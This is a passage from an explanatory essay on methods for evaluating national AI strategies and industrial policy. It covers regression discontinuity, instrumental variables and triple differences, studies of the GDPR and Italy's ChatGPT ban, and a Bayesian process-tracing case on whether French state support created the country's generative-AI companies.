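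A pilot may also work better than the same policy would elsewhere. Wang and Yang found that local governments spent almost 5% more in the relevant area while they were testing a policy, especially where officials had good chances of promotion. The extra spending did not appear when the policy went national. An estimate from 18 cities that made this kind of extra effort would poorly predict the policy's effect in the other 250, even if it were exactly right for the 18.

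Comparisons within a country also remove any effect that the national strategy had equally everywhere. China published its national AI plan in 2017, two years before the first zone. Suppose the plan raised the share of firms using AI by 5 percentage points in every city, and the zones added another 2. A study of the zones would correctly report 2 points, and the year fixed effects would absorb the 5 along with every other national change.

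## What evaluations of industrial and digital policy have achieved

Governments have supported favoured industries for much longer than they have had AI strategies, and the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) took effect six years before its AI Act. Economists who study these older policies have often found better comparisons than the Chinese pilot zones offer. In their most credible studies, whether a policy covered a firm or region did not depend on that firm's or region's own prospects. This is rarely true of national AI strategies as a whole, though it is true of some programmes within them.

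### Why heavily supported industries often do worse

*The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024), a review of the field, defines industrial policy as government action that explicitly aims to change what an economy produces, in pursuit of some public goal. Most AI strategies fit that definition. Early studies mostly compared industries within a country and usually found that those with more subsidies or trade protection were less productive. Many economists concluded that the policies had failed.

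Juhász and colleagues use a simple model to show that a government that made no mistakes could produce the same pattern. In the model, an industry's growth is

g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s)

Here A is how fast the industry could grow if nothing held it back. θ is the size of the market failure, from 0 to 1, such as firms doing too little research because competitors can copy the results. The subsidy is s, and φα(s) is the cost of running it, which rises at an increasing rate as the subsidy grows. If A is 10% and the cost is 5s² percentage points, the subsidy that maximises growth equals θ.

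| Industry | Market failure (θ) | Best subsidy | Growth without subsidy | Growth with subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 20% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| Q | 0.6 | 60% | 4.0% | 5.8% |

The government is right to favour Q, because the subsidy adds 1.8 points to Q's growth and only 0.2 to P's. But an analyst who saw only the subsidies and the final growth rates would find that Q received three times the subsidy and grew more slowly. A negative correlation would also appear if a government gave the most money to its political friends, so the analyst couldn't tell from the correlation which kind of government it was. Similarly, if the countries with the best-funded AI strategies had the slowest growth in AI use, the money might have been wasted or might have gone where it was most needed.

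### Changes in eligibility rules

Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, studied a British programme that subsidised investment by firms in struggling areas to support jobs. European rules determined which areas were eligible. An area could become eligible because its economy got worse, and an ordinary recovery would then look like an effect of the subsidy. But it could also become eligible because the rules changed.

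If the EU lowers the unemployment threshold for aid from 10% to 8%, an area where unemployment has been 9% for years becomes eligible although nothing there has changed. Criscuolo and colleagues used such rule changes to build an instrumental variable, so that their estimates would depend on these shifts in eligibility and not on local slumps.

"Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy", a 2019 study of investment subsidies in Britain, found that raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10%. The whole effect came from small firms. Large firms took the money without increasing their activity, and the programme did not raise productivity. A ministry that reported only how much money it had paid out would have counted the subsidies to large firms as a success. If large firms received half of the money, each extra job cost the government twice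 as much as it would have in a programme for small firms alone.

No outside body decides which countries may have an AI strategy, so evaluators can't use this method for a strategy as a whole. They could use it for a scheme with a size limit, such as a loan programme for small firms, especially if the government later moved the limit.

The method fails if firms can choose which side of a threshold they are on. In October 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on computing performance and the speed of data transfer between chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, then sold Chinese customers versions with connections slow enough to avoid the restrictions. Differences between chips on either side of the threshold would therefore partly reflect Nvidia's redesign. Likewise, a company with 249 employees may put off hiring one more to stay eligible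 for a grant.

Subsidies can also affect places that are not eligible. Juhász and colleagues review recent regional studies, most of which found little sign that areas gained jobs at their neighbours' expense. But they also describe a study of Japan's Technopolis programme, which gave tax breaks for high-tech manufacturing outside the main cities in the 1980s. Among firms with several plants, the increase in employment was more than six times larger at plants in regions outside the programme than at plants inside it. Simply comparing regions inside and outside the programme would badly underestimate such an effect. Evaluations of subsidies for AI software could have the same problem, since a firm subsidised in one city can use the software in all its offices.

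### Ranked applicants

The US Small Business Innovation Research programme pays small firms to develop new technology. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy’s Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) used data on more than 4,500 firms that applied to two offices of the energy department between 1995 and 2013. Firms that had narrowly missed out on a grant were a good comparison group for those that received one.

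On average, 11 firms applied to each competition and 1.7 won. Officials ranked the applicants without knowing where the cutoff would fall, and a separate office decided how many would get money. Firms just above the cutoff should therefore be much like those just below it, and Howell checked that they were similar before the award.

She also controlled for rank, because better firms rank higher and would probably do better anyway. This example shows why that matters:

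| Position | Award? | Later patents |
|---|---|---|
| Second above the cutoff | Yes | 6 |
| First above the cutoff | Yes | 5 |
| First below the cutoff | No | 2 |
| Second below the cutoff | No | 1 |

Award winners average 5.5 patents and losers 1.5, a difference of 4. But among firms with the same award status, each step up the ranking goes with one more patent. The firm just above the cutoff has 5 patents and would therefore have had 3 without the award, so the effect is 2. This method is called a *regression discontinuity design*.

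The programme has two stages. In 2013, firms could win up to $150,000 in the first, and the winners could then apply for up to $1 million more. The estimated effects are:

| Outcome | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by citations | +250% | +100% |
| Employees | +19% | Not significant |
| Payroll | +29% | Not significant |
| Revenue | +15% | Not significant |
| Average wages | +11% | Not significant |

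Howell (2017) found in *Financing Innovation* that a first-stage award also roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. In a 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, she reported that the chance rose from 10% to 19%.

The second-stage estimates are less reliable. Each competition had too few applicants to compare firms near the cutoff, so Howell compared all winners with all losers, which would tend to make the grants look better than they were. Even so, she found no significant effect on growth. One reason may be that many of the most promising firms did not apply for the larger second-stage grant. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her research for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports that nearly 40% of first-stage winners did not apply, and that a disproportionate number of these firms had raised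 venture capital.

The design of a programme can matter more than its budget. Howell and her co-authors also studied the US Air Force, which ran two kinds of research competition side by side after 2018. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specified the technology it wanted, such as a replacement for a particular silver paint. In open competitions, firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Winning an open competition made firms more likely to sell their technology to the military, raise venture capital and patent, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on these outcomes. An average effect of "public research funding" in AI strategies could hide differences just as large.

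Many AI strategies include programmes that evaluators could study in this way, since governments choose among applicants for grants, research chairs and computing time. Small samples are the main obstacle. Suppose an evaluator compared the 44 companies that won money from Canada's AI Compute Access Fund with 44 that just missed out, and the awards raised the chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, as in Howell's study. The standard error would be about 7.4 points, so the minimum detectable effect would be about 21 points, more than twice the assumed effect of 9 points. Detecting an effect that small would take about 240 winners and as many near misses.

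The result would also apply only to firms near the cutoff. It would help a government decide whether to fund a few more applicants, but the effect may be different for the top-ranked firms, which may have been able to raise the money elsewhere.

### A whole industrial drive

South Korea's heavy-industry drive of the 1970s is closer in scope to a national strategy. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, explains that it began as a response to a security crisis. In 1969, President Nixon announced that Asian allies could no longer count on American troops to defend them, and South Korea had no arms industry of its own. In 1973, President Park Chung-hee's government began directing cheap loans and tax breaks to steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The drive ended after Park's assassination in 1979.

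Lane compared the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. Output grew over 100% more in the targeted industries than in the others, and labour productivity grew over 15% more. The targeted industries were also 10 percentage points more likely to become competitive on world markets. The estimated average effect on output is about 130% in a detailed dataset that begins in 1970. In a coarser dataset that begins in 1967, it is about 80%, with a confidence interval from about 18% to 177%.

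The crisis explains when the drive began, but not why the government chose these industries. Officials picked ones they thought Korea could master, partly by following Japan's example, so the industries might have grown quickly anyway. Lane responds that output in targeted and other industries grew at similar rates before 1973, although such tests often miss diverging trends and the detailed data cover only three years before then. Lane's better evidence is that foreign lenders had refused to finance earlier projects, and the World Bank had concluded that Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. These outsiders were judging the industries' prospects without the drive before the results were known, though lenders can be wrong.

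Lane also compared Korean industries with the same industries in other countries, using a *triple difference*:

estimated effect = (targeted − other industries, at home) − (the same difference abroad)

where each term is a change over time. Suppose that, after a country adopts an AI strategy, its AI sector grows by 30% and its other industries by 10%, while the figures abroad are 24% and 9%. The estimate is 20 − 15 = 5 points. A worldwide AI boom drops out because it affects the AI sector in both places, and a national recession drops out if it affects all of a country's industries equally.

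The method assumes that the strategy does not affect the other industries, which is rarely true of AI strategies because most aim to spread AI throughout the economy. If the strategy raised growth in the other industries by 3 points, the estimate would be 3 points too low. Lane found a similar spillover in Korea, where industries that bought materials from the targeted ones also expanded.

The Korean drive was also much bigger than any AI strategy described so far. Subsidised "policy loans" made up half of the country's domestic credit, and their interest rates averaged 5 percentage points below the benchmark. A policy of that size can have effects large enough to distinguish from noise. Even so, some of the export gains appeared only after 1979, so an evaluation halfway through the drive would have missed them.

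### An instrument for 177 countries

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) study by Baquié and colleagues covers 177 countries and 31 manufacturing industries from 2009 to 2019. It found no average effect on domestic patents over four years, and it shows how hard it is to find a credible comparison on that scale.

Governments may support industries in which innovation is already growing, so the researchers built an instrumental variable from other countries' policies. For each country and industry, they added up the new protectionist policies, such as export subsidies, that other countries had adopted in *other* industries, giving more weight to countries that voted differently from it at the United Nations. They assumed that governments retaliate against their political rivals' policies, and that a rival's policy on textiles, for example, has no direct effect on steel patents.

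Each additional policy raised patent applications from foreign inventors by 1.4% in the first two years, but the effect then disappeared. The researchers suggest that foreign firms were filing sooner for inventions they already had. An evaluator who stopped after two years could have reported the increase as a rise in innovation.

The researchers built the instrument from rivals' policies in other industries to avoid relying on those in the same industry, but the estimate relies on them anyway. Suppose a country's rivals adopt 10 new policies, of which four concern steel and one concerns textiles. The instrument is then 6 for the country's steel industry and 9 for its textile industry. But the regression also includes a separate effect for every country in every year, which removes whatever is common to all of a country's industries, including the total of 10. This leaves −4 for steel and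 −1 for textiles, which are the numbers of rivals' policies in the same industry with a minus sign. Those policies could easily affect patents directly, for example if a rival's steel subsidies made research less profitable for steelmakers elsewhere.

The researchers note that even with a perfect instrument, the estimate would apply only to policies that governments adopted in retaliation, which may be less well targeted than others. The instrument worked poorly for support to young industries, which is more like an AI strategy. For those industries they used an ordinary regression, which showed a rise of about 1% in domestic patents after two years. Ordinary regression also showed a small rise for other industries, but it disappeared with the instrument, and the researchers attribute it to governments choosing industries that were already doing well. The same bias could explain some of the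 result for young industries, although patenting there was not rising noticeably before the policies.

The data also count policies without measuring their size, so a small scheme counts as much as a huge one.

### Digital laws and the missing comparison group

Digital laws have clear dates and affect many firms, but they often affect companies outside their territory too. This makes it hard to find unaffected firms.

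In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They report that the GDPR drove about a third of available apps out of the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using an economic model of the app market, they estimate that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to users by about a third in the long run.

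Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, object that the study had no control group and probably overestimates how many apps left because of the GDPR. This objection is serious because, for example, the numbers would look the same if Google had removed abandoned apps in the same months. The long-run estimates have the same problem to the extent that they attribute the fall in new apps to the law. The estimates also leave out the law's intended benefit. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a digest of the study, reports that European apps became less intrusive.

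A control group would be hard to find. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU, and many developers release one version of an app worldwide. An American app may therefore change because of a European law. Investors can also respond by moving their money elsewhere. In this example, a law reduces some activity in the EU by 10% in every case:

| What happens outside the EU | Change in EU | Change elsewhere | Estimated effect (points) |
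|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10% | 0% | −10 |
| Companies follow the law worldwide | −10% | −6% | −4 |
| Activity moves out of the EU | −10% | +4% | −14 |

Studies of venture investment have comparison groups, so they avoid the main problem with the app study. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared investment in EU technology firms with investment elsewhere and found that EU firms received less after the law took effect. In a summary for Competition Policy International, they report that the number of deals involving foreign investors fell by 22.2% in the EU relative to the United States.

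*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that investors moved towards ventures closer to home. Because something else could have discouraged investment in Europe in 2018, another version of the paper uses a triple difference, which compares data-dependent industries with other industries in both Europe and the United States. In Europe's data-dependent industries, the number of funding rounds with US investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison.

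A general loss of confidence in Europe would not explain that result, because it would also have affected industries that use little data. But the triple difference does not remove the third problem in the table. If the European and American groups had started at the same size, and every round lost in Europe had gone to a data-heavy American firm, the true fall in Europe would have been only about 11%.

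AI laws in individual US states will raise the same difficulty. The 50 states act at different times, which suits a staggered difference-in-differences design. But if a law covers any company with customers in the state, and companies don't build a separate product for that state, the law will also affect other states, and they will no longer be a clean comparison.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

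Italy's temporary loss of ChatGPT in 2023 provided an unusually sharp test of the short-run effect of access to AI. At the end of March, the country's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks. Hardly anyone could have prepared for the ban, and other EU countries are a natural comparison group because they had the same data protection law but kept access.

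The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used hourly data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for more than 8,000 users in Italy and other European countries. They estimated in 2023 that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. They also found that use of tools to bypass the block rose.

This is convincing evidence of disruption, since little else could have halved the work of Italian programmers in those two days. But losing a tool overnight is different from never having had it. The recovery doesn't show that ChatGPT made no lasting difference to programmers, because many had probably regained access. The study also can't show what Italy would gain from years of wider AI use, which is the usual aim of a strategy.

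### The AI Act has several start dates

The Italian ban began within days of becoming public, while the GDPR became law in April 2016 and took effect in May 2018. Companies could change their plans during those two years, so the choice of baseline matters. Suppose investors made 100 deals a month before the law passed, 94 just before it took effect and 80 afterwards. The fall is 15% from the later baseline and 20% from the earlier one. If investors had instead rushed to complete deals before the deadline and made 106 a month, the later baseline would give a fall of 25%.

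The AI Act has even more possible start dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposed the Act |
| August 2024 | The Act entered into force |
| February 2025 | Its bans on certain uses of AI began to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties began for makers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained powers to enforce those duties |

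The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models before August 2026, so estimates that use earlier data mainly capture anticipation of those rules. The LSE study of EU regulation is an extreme case, because its patent data ended a year after the Act was proposed. Anticipation is still an effect of the Act, as when a company cancels a European product because it expects a fine. But this effect could grow or fade once companies see how strictly the Commission enforces the rules.

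Evidence on enforcement will take time. AI patents take an average of about 2.7 years to develop, as measured in the 42-country study of inventors, so most patents from research that began after August 2026 will appear in 2029 or later. Investment data will be available sooner.

A more lasting problem is that only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most advanced general-purpose models. Evaluators could measure how much later each company releases its models in the EU than in the United States. The AI Act could affect this delay directly, and a company's American release is a natural comparison. But the GDPR and the EU's competition rules for large technology companies can also delay a release, so a delay alone would not show that the AI Act caused it.

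### What the credible studies share, and what they miss

The most convincing results mostly come from evaluations of a single programme or rule that had a sharp cutoff or date, covered many firms or people, and was judged on an outcome it could affect directly. Few national AI strategies meet all four conditions.

| Study | What separated similar cases | Outcome | Nearest equivalent in an AI strategy |
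|---|---|---|---|
| Criscuolo and colleagues | Changes in EU eligibility rules | Local manufacturing jobs | A change in the size limit of a scheme for small firms |
| Howell | Rank just above or below a cutoff | Applicants' patents, jobs and revenue | Ranked applications for grants or computing time |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky | A sudden national ban | Programmers' output over a few days | Sudden access to a public supercomputer |
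| Lane | A drive that outside events started and ended | Output of the targeted industries | None, because strategies are smaller and aim at most industries |

Lane's study comes closest to evaluating a whole strategy, but it also depends most on judgement about why officials chose their industries and what can be inferred from lenders' doubts.

A supporter of AI strategies could object that these studies miss the effects that matter most. Governments publish strategies to coordinate many programmes and to change an economy over decades, and a study of grants near the funding cutoff can't measure either effect. Juhász and colleagues share much of this concern. They think the main weakness of natural experiments is that the experiments are often too artificial to guide real policy, and they note that recent studies of public research can reveal little about what would otherwise have happened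 to the whole economy.

Juhász and colleagues also argue that a well-designed study may not settle the debate. If a study finds that subsidies worked where an outside rule happened to direct them, an opponent can reply that politicians would normally have sent the money to their friends. If it finds that the subsidies failed, a supporter can reply that careful officials would have chosen better than the rule did. They apply the same argument to Criscuolo's study, where the eligibility rules came from Brussels. A government that wrote its own rules might choose areas better or worse.

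Studies of individual firms can make a successful policy look like a failure. Juhász and colleagues describe research on early mechanized cotton mills in France. Many of these mills had badly laid out factories and were very inefficient, and later mills copied the layouts that worked. A subsidy for the early mills would have looked wasteful in a comparison of firms, although the whole industry learned from their mistakes. Subsidies for the first firms to use AI could look wasteful for the same reason.

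This objection limits what the credible studies can prove, but they are still a useful check on larger claims. If a government says that its subsidies will raise GDP by persuading firms to use AI, and a good study finds that they persuade none, that part of the claim fails. The government would then need evidence that some other benefit, such as lessons for other firms, makes up for it. A positive result is weaker evidence for the claim, because firms can adopt AI without becoming more productive.

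Some researchers have looked for larger effects by studying very large programmes. Juhász and colleagues report evidence that US research spending in the Second World War shaped where innovation happened for decades afterwards, and that the Apollo programme raised manufacturing output near its sites. But all of the long-run effect of the wartime spending came from the 5% of places that had been most innovative beforehand. NASA received 0.7% of US GDP in the mid-1960s, more than 50 times the share of its GDP that France budgeted each year for the second phase of its AI strategy.

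## Process tracing: following the steps from policy to outcome

*Process tracing* looks closely at a single case, whereas the methods so far compare a country, city or firm with others that did not get the policy. Researchers write down each step by which a policy would have produced an outcome, then use documents, dates and testimony to check whether those steps happened and whether another explanation fits better. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, stresses that the evidence must be *diagnostic*, meaning it helps tell one explanation from another.

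France's generative-AI companies make a good test case for process tracing. The Cour des comptes found that France had one developer of generative AI in early 2023 and about ten a few months later. It credits part of this increase to the government's new focus on generative AI. The government went further in *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025), crediting its strategy since 2018 with making France an AI champion.

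### Naming the rivals before looking

The claim that the state produced these companies depends on several smaller claims: that officials noticed the opportunity, that the national AI coordinator met the founders, and that the state offered computing time and grants. It also requires that this help led founders to set up companies in France, or train models, that they otherwise would not have. If any of these claims is false, that route from policy to outcome fails, although the policy may have worked by another route.

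Researchers also need to list rival explanations and work out what each predicts at every step before they look at the evidence. Otherwise almost anything they find can seem to fit the explanation they started with. For the French case, the predictions might be:

| Explanation | Timing | Computing | Founders | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State support | Help comes before companies start or raise money | Public machines | Chose France after talks with officials | France ahead of similar countries |
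| Worldwide boom | Companies start soon after ChatGPT, with or without help | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Similar growth everywhere |
| Private money | Investment comes before public help | Rented from private firms | No clear prediction | Growth where investors spend most |
| Talent from companies' Paris laboratories | Staff leave to found companies | No clear prediction | Worked at Google or Meta | Growth near large laboratories |

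Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, argue that researchers should compare a claim with specific rival claims, not simply with the possibility that it is false. In their example, a suspect's glove found at a murder scene is strong evidence against him if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. Similarly, a meeting between the coordinator and a founder is stronger evidence of the state's influence if officials rarely met founders than if they met everyone in the field.

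### Four kinds of test

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on the chance of finding it if the claim is true and the chance of finding it if the claim is false. Researchers traditionally sort evidence into four tests. The numbers below are illustrative, and the last two columns assume that the researcher initially gave the claim a 30% chance of being true.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
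|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 5% | 63% | 27% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 89% | 2% |

Straw-in-the-wind evidence only slightly raises or lowers confidence in a claim. A claim must pass a hoop test to stay plausible, but passing does little to confirm it. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports a claim, but its absence does little to weaken the claim, because most true claims leave no such evidence. A doubly decisive test strongly supports a claim that passes and makes one that fails implausible, but BetterEvaluation, a site for evaluators, warns that such evidence is rarely available to evaluators.

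The same clue can serve as different tests, depending on what the researcher assumes. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which someone kills a racehorse trainer with a savage blow. One suspect is timid. If Holmes assumes that a timid man would never strike such a blow, the suspect fails a hoop test and Holmes can rule him out. If Holmes assumes only that a timid man would be unlikely to do so, the suspect's timidity is a straw-in-the-wind test and he remains a suspect.

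Several weak clues can add up. If five independent clues are each 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, together they raise the claim's probability from 30% to about 76%.

### How to update a belief, and how to get it wrong

The last two columns of the table come from Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds, it is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

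A 30% chance corresponds to odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If the evidence is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.71. The probability is then 1.71/2.71, or about 63%.

Suppose an official says in an interview that the coordinator persuaded a founder to stay in France, and a second official tells the same story. If the two know about it independently, the researcher can multiply the odds by four again, which raises the probability to 0.87. But if the second official only heard the story from the first, the second interview adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 0.63.

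In practice, two accounts are often partly independent. Fairfield and Charman therefore say researchers should ask how surprising each new piece of evidence is, given the evidence they have already counted. If, given the first official's account, the second official's account is only 1.5 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.72.

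They also recommend treating testimony as evidence that a particular person made a claim, not as proof that the claim is true. A founder who hopes to win government contracts has a reason to praise the government's help even if it made no difference. If the founder would praise it 80% of the time when it mattered and 60% of the time when it did not, the praise raises a 30% belief that the help mattered to only 36%.

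Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, the unit used for the loudness of sound:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(chance if the claim is true ÷ chance if a rival is true)

Evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false has a weight of 6 decibels. They consider this noticeable but too weak to be a smoking gun, and suggest about 30 decibels for decisive evidence. Evidence of that weight is a thousand times as likely if the claim is true, and would raise a 30% belief in the claim to 99.8%. By this standard, few interviews with people who benefited from an AI strategy could be decisive.

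### Did the state create France's generative-AI companies?

The grants fail a hoop test as an explanation for the first wave of companies. The main programme, worth €58 million, funded shared resources for generative AI. The Cour des comptes reports these dates for the generative-AI part of the strategy:

| Measure | Announced | First money committed | Paid by 30 June 2025 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
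| Grants for shared resources | June 2023 | June 2024 | 9.0 |
| Extension of the Jean Zay supercomputer | June 2023 | December 2023 | 39.6 |
| Support engineers for Jean Zay | June 2023 | December 2024 | 1.3 |
| Grants for partnerships between suppliers and users | April 2024 | None by June 2025 | 0 |

If about ten developers appeared within months of early 2023, money that the state first committed in June 2024 could not have paid for their creation. With the hoop-test numbers above, this evidence would lower the probability that grants were the main cause from 30% to about 4%. By mid-2025, the state had paid out €50 million for generative AI, including a small language project. That is about 2% of the Sénat's €2.4 billion figure for the cost of the whole strategy.

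Grants could still have mattered before anyone received them. The Cour says the call for projects helped companies just entering the field to raise money, and encouraged some to develop open models, especially for images. The effect on fundraising is plausible, because an investor may value a start-up more highly if a grant seems likely. Investors' documents from late 2023 could show whether they took the grants into account.

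Mistral AI, the best-known of the new companies, started too early for that. According to the Timelines wiki page *Timeline of Mistral AI*, three researchers founded it in April 2023, two months before the government announced the grants. The company raised €105 million in June 2023, nearly twice the budget of the main grant programme. An evaluator should check who invested before calling this private money, since Bpifrance, the public bank that runs the grants, also invests in companies.

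The public supercomputer Jean Zay has been available since 2019, and companies and academics can use it free of charge for open research, according to CNRS's *Jean Zay supercomputer*. It could therefore have helped the first wave. But after four years with it, France still had only one developer, which suggests that the machine does not explain the sudden growth in 2023. Its extension opened only in May 2025, according to *2025, année charnière pour l'Intelligence artificielle au service de la science*, a review by GENCI, the body that provides France's national supercomputers. That was too late to explain the growth.

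Documents about Mistral's computing point mostly to private suppliers. In CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds*, Mistral's technology chief says its models "were trained 100% on CoreWeave infrastructure", and that without it the models would have been delayed by at least a few months. This is marketing from CoreWeave, an American cloud company, which probably chose flattering quotes. Google Cloud (December 2023) announced that Mistral would also use its machines to build larger models.

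But in *Which Mistral datacenter was used for training*, an online discussion, a user replying to niko32 cited Mistral's launch announcement as evidence that the company had used Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. Both accounts could be right if they concern different models. Even if Mistral did use Leonardo, that help did not come from Jean Zay. Another French company, Dragon LLM, also got help from outside the national strategy. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* describes how the company won EU support and used Leonardo and a second European machine.

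The evidence that Jean Zay contributed is much stronger for other models. GENCI documents that Lucie-7B, an open language model centred on French, was trained there. The Paris company LightOn used 800,000 hours on the new extension's chips in 2025 to train a product that Bpifrance had also supported, which is good evidence that public help contributed to that product. However, LightOn dates from 2016, two years before the national strategy, and was already on the stock market by the end of 2024, so this help cannot explain why the company exists.

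GENCI's figures also need checking, because its total for all industrial use of the extension, about 630,000 hours a year, is less than it reports for LightOn alone. Either GENCI counted hours differently for the two figures or one of them is wrong.

The careers of Mistral's founders fit the rival explanation about company laboratories. CoreWeave reports that Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind to found Mistral with Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, who had worked at Meta's Paris laboratory. Mistral AI's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* traces the company's origins to 2022, when AI was advancing but large technology companies were becoming more secretive. This account explains the company's origins without relying on support from the French state.

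Public education probably helped too, since Mensch has ties to École polytechnique, a state engineering school. But such schools are much older than the AI strategy and would have existed without it. The laboratories are harder to classify. If the strategy persuaded any of them to open or expand in Paris, that part of the rival explanation would belong to the government's explanation, with the laboratories as an extra step between the policy and the outcome. An evaluator could test this by comparing the dates when they opened or expanded with the dates of the strategy, and looking for company documents that explain the choice of Paris.

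The best remaining argument that the state made a difference concerns the coordinator. According to the Cour, this official met the main people in the field, often before they had created their companies or chosen to develop them in France, so the meetings could have influenced those decisions. But a good coordinator would have met the most promising founders whether or not they needed persuading, so the meetings are only straw-in-the-wind evidence. Smoking-gun evidence would be an email or a business plan from before a company's creation in which the founders compare Paris with London, for example, and choose Paris because of something the coordinator offered.

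Testimony could help to fill the gap. Mensch answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026), three weeks after Bpifrance's managers appeared (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 30*, 2026). An evaluator could compare both accounts with documents from 2023. French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview* reports that Mensch had previously told the Senate about problems with fundraising and recruitment in France. That testimony is weak evidence against the state's influence, because founders who want more help will complain even if the state has already helped them.

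Comparison with other countries slightly favours a cause specific to France. The worldwide boom reached all of Europe, but the Cour says France comes first in Europe for generative AI in several rankings, ahead of the UK. The presence of company laboratories does not obviously explain that lead, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. French policy might explain it, but so might French investors or the founders' wish to live in Paris.

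The evidence counts heavily against grants as the main cause of the first wave. It supports the view that Jean Zay contributed to particular models, but leaves the coordinator's influence uncertain. Mistral and LightOn may not be typical, and the Cour does not name the ten developers or give dates for them where it reports their number. To judge the government's claim, an evaluator would have to trace all ten.

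### Objections and replies

Critics can object that the probabilities are subjective. Two researchers who agree on every document may still disagree about how likely it would be if the claim were false:

| Initial belief | Evidence 2 times likelier | 4 times likelier | 8 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% |
| 30% | 46% | 63% | 77% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |

Fairfield and Charman accept that such numbers are partly arbitrary. They suggest starting with equal probabilities for each hypothesis, or trying several starting points, and showing how much the conclusion changes. They did this for a study of Chile's 2005 tax reform, weighing six observations against four hypotheses. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, points out that researchers have to make these judgements anyway and that the numbers make them visible. A reader can then see, for example, that two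 experts disagree about one interview rather than the whole case. The numbers may still look more precise than they are, so a range is usually better than a single figure.

A more serious problem is that researchers usually trace successes. Suppose the coordinator met 20 teams and eight of them founded companies, but eight of another 20 similar teams that had no meeting also founded companies. The meetings had no effect, but a researcher who studied only the eight successes that followed a meeting would find a meeting before each one. Researchers can reduce this problem by also tracing teams that failed, left France or got no help, ideally drawn at random from a list such as the applicants for a grant. The ten French developers are all successes, so even a perfect history of each would not solve this problem.

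Process tracing also gives no estimate of the size of an effect. Strong evidence that the state helped one company would not show whether France would have had nine developers without the strategy or only three. Researchers can partly deal with this by writing hypotheses about size. In this example, the evidence is that the state committed no grants until June 2024, and each hypothesis starts with the same probability:

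| Developers France would have had without the policy | Chance of such late grants | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 50% | 56% |
| 5 to 8 | 30% | 33% |
| Fewer than 5 | 10% | 11% |

This gives a rough range and is no substitute for a comparison group, but it does help when several causes work together, as they often do. The boom may have created the opportunity, company laboratories may have supplied the founders, and the state may have influenced where they settled. Showing that one of these causes operated does not rule out the others. Fairfield and Charman argue that researchers can still turn overlapping causes into separate hypotheses, such as "mostly the state", "both about equally" and "mostly private factors". "Mostly" is difficult to define precisely, but one way is to use a number of companies.

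*Contribution analysis*, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed around 2000, is less ambitious. Evaluators judge whether it is reasonable to conclude that a policy contributed to an outcome, without estimating how much of the outcome it caused. They begin with a theory of how the policy should work, including its assumptions and the other influences on the outcome. They then gather existing evidence, write an account of the policy's contribution, and revise it after collecting more evidence on its weakest points. The conclusion is reasonable if the theory is plausible, the government carried out the planned activities, the expected steps followed, and the evaluators have accounted for the other influences.

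For LightOn's 2025 product, the first three conditions seem to hold. The state provided computing time, the company used it, and a product resulted. To check the fourth, an evaluator would need to find out whether LightOn could have rented the computing power elsewhere. For the first wave of companies, the second condition does not hold, because the state had not yet handed out the grants.

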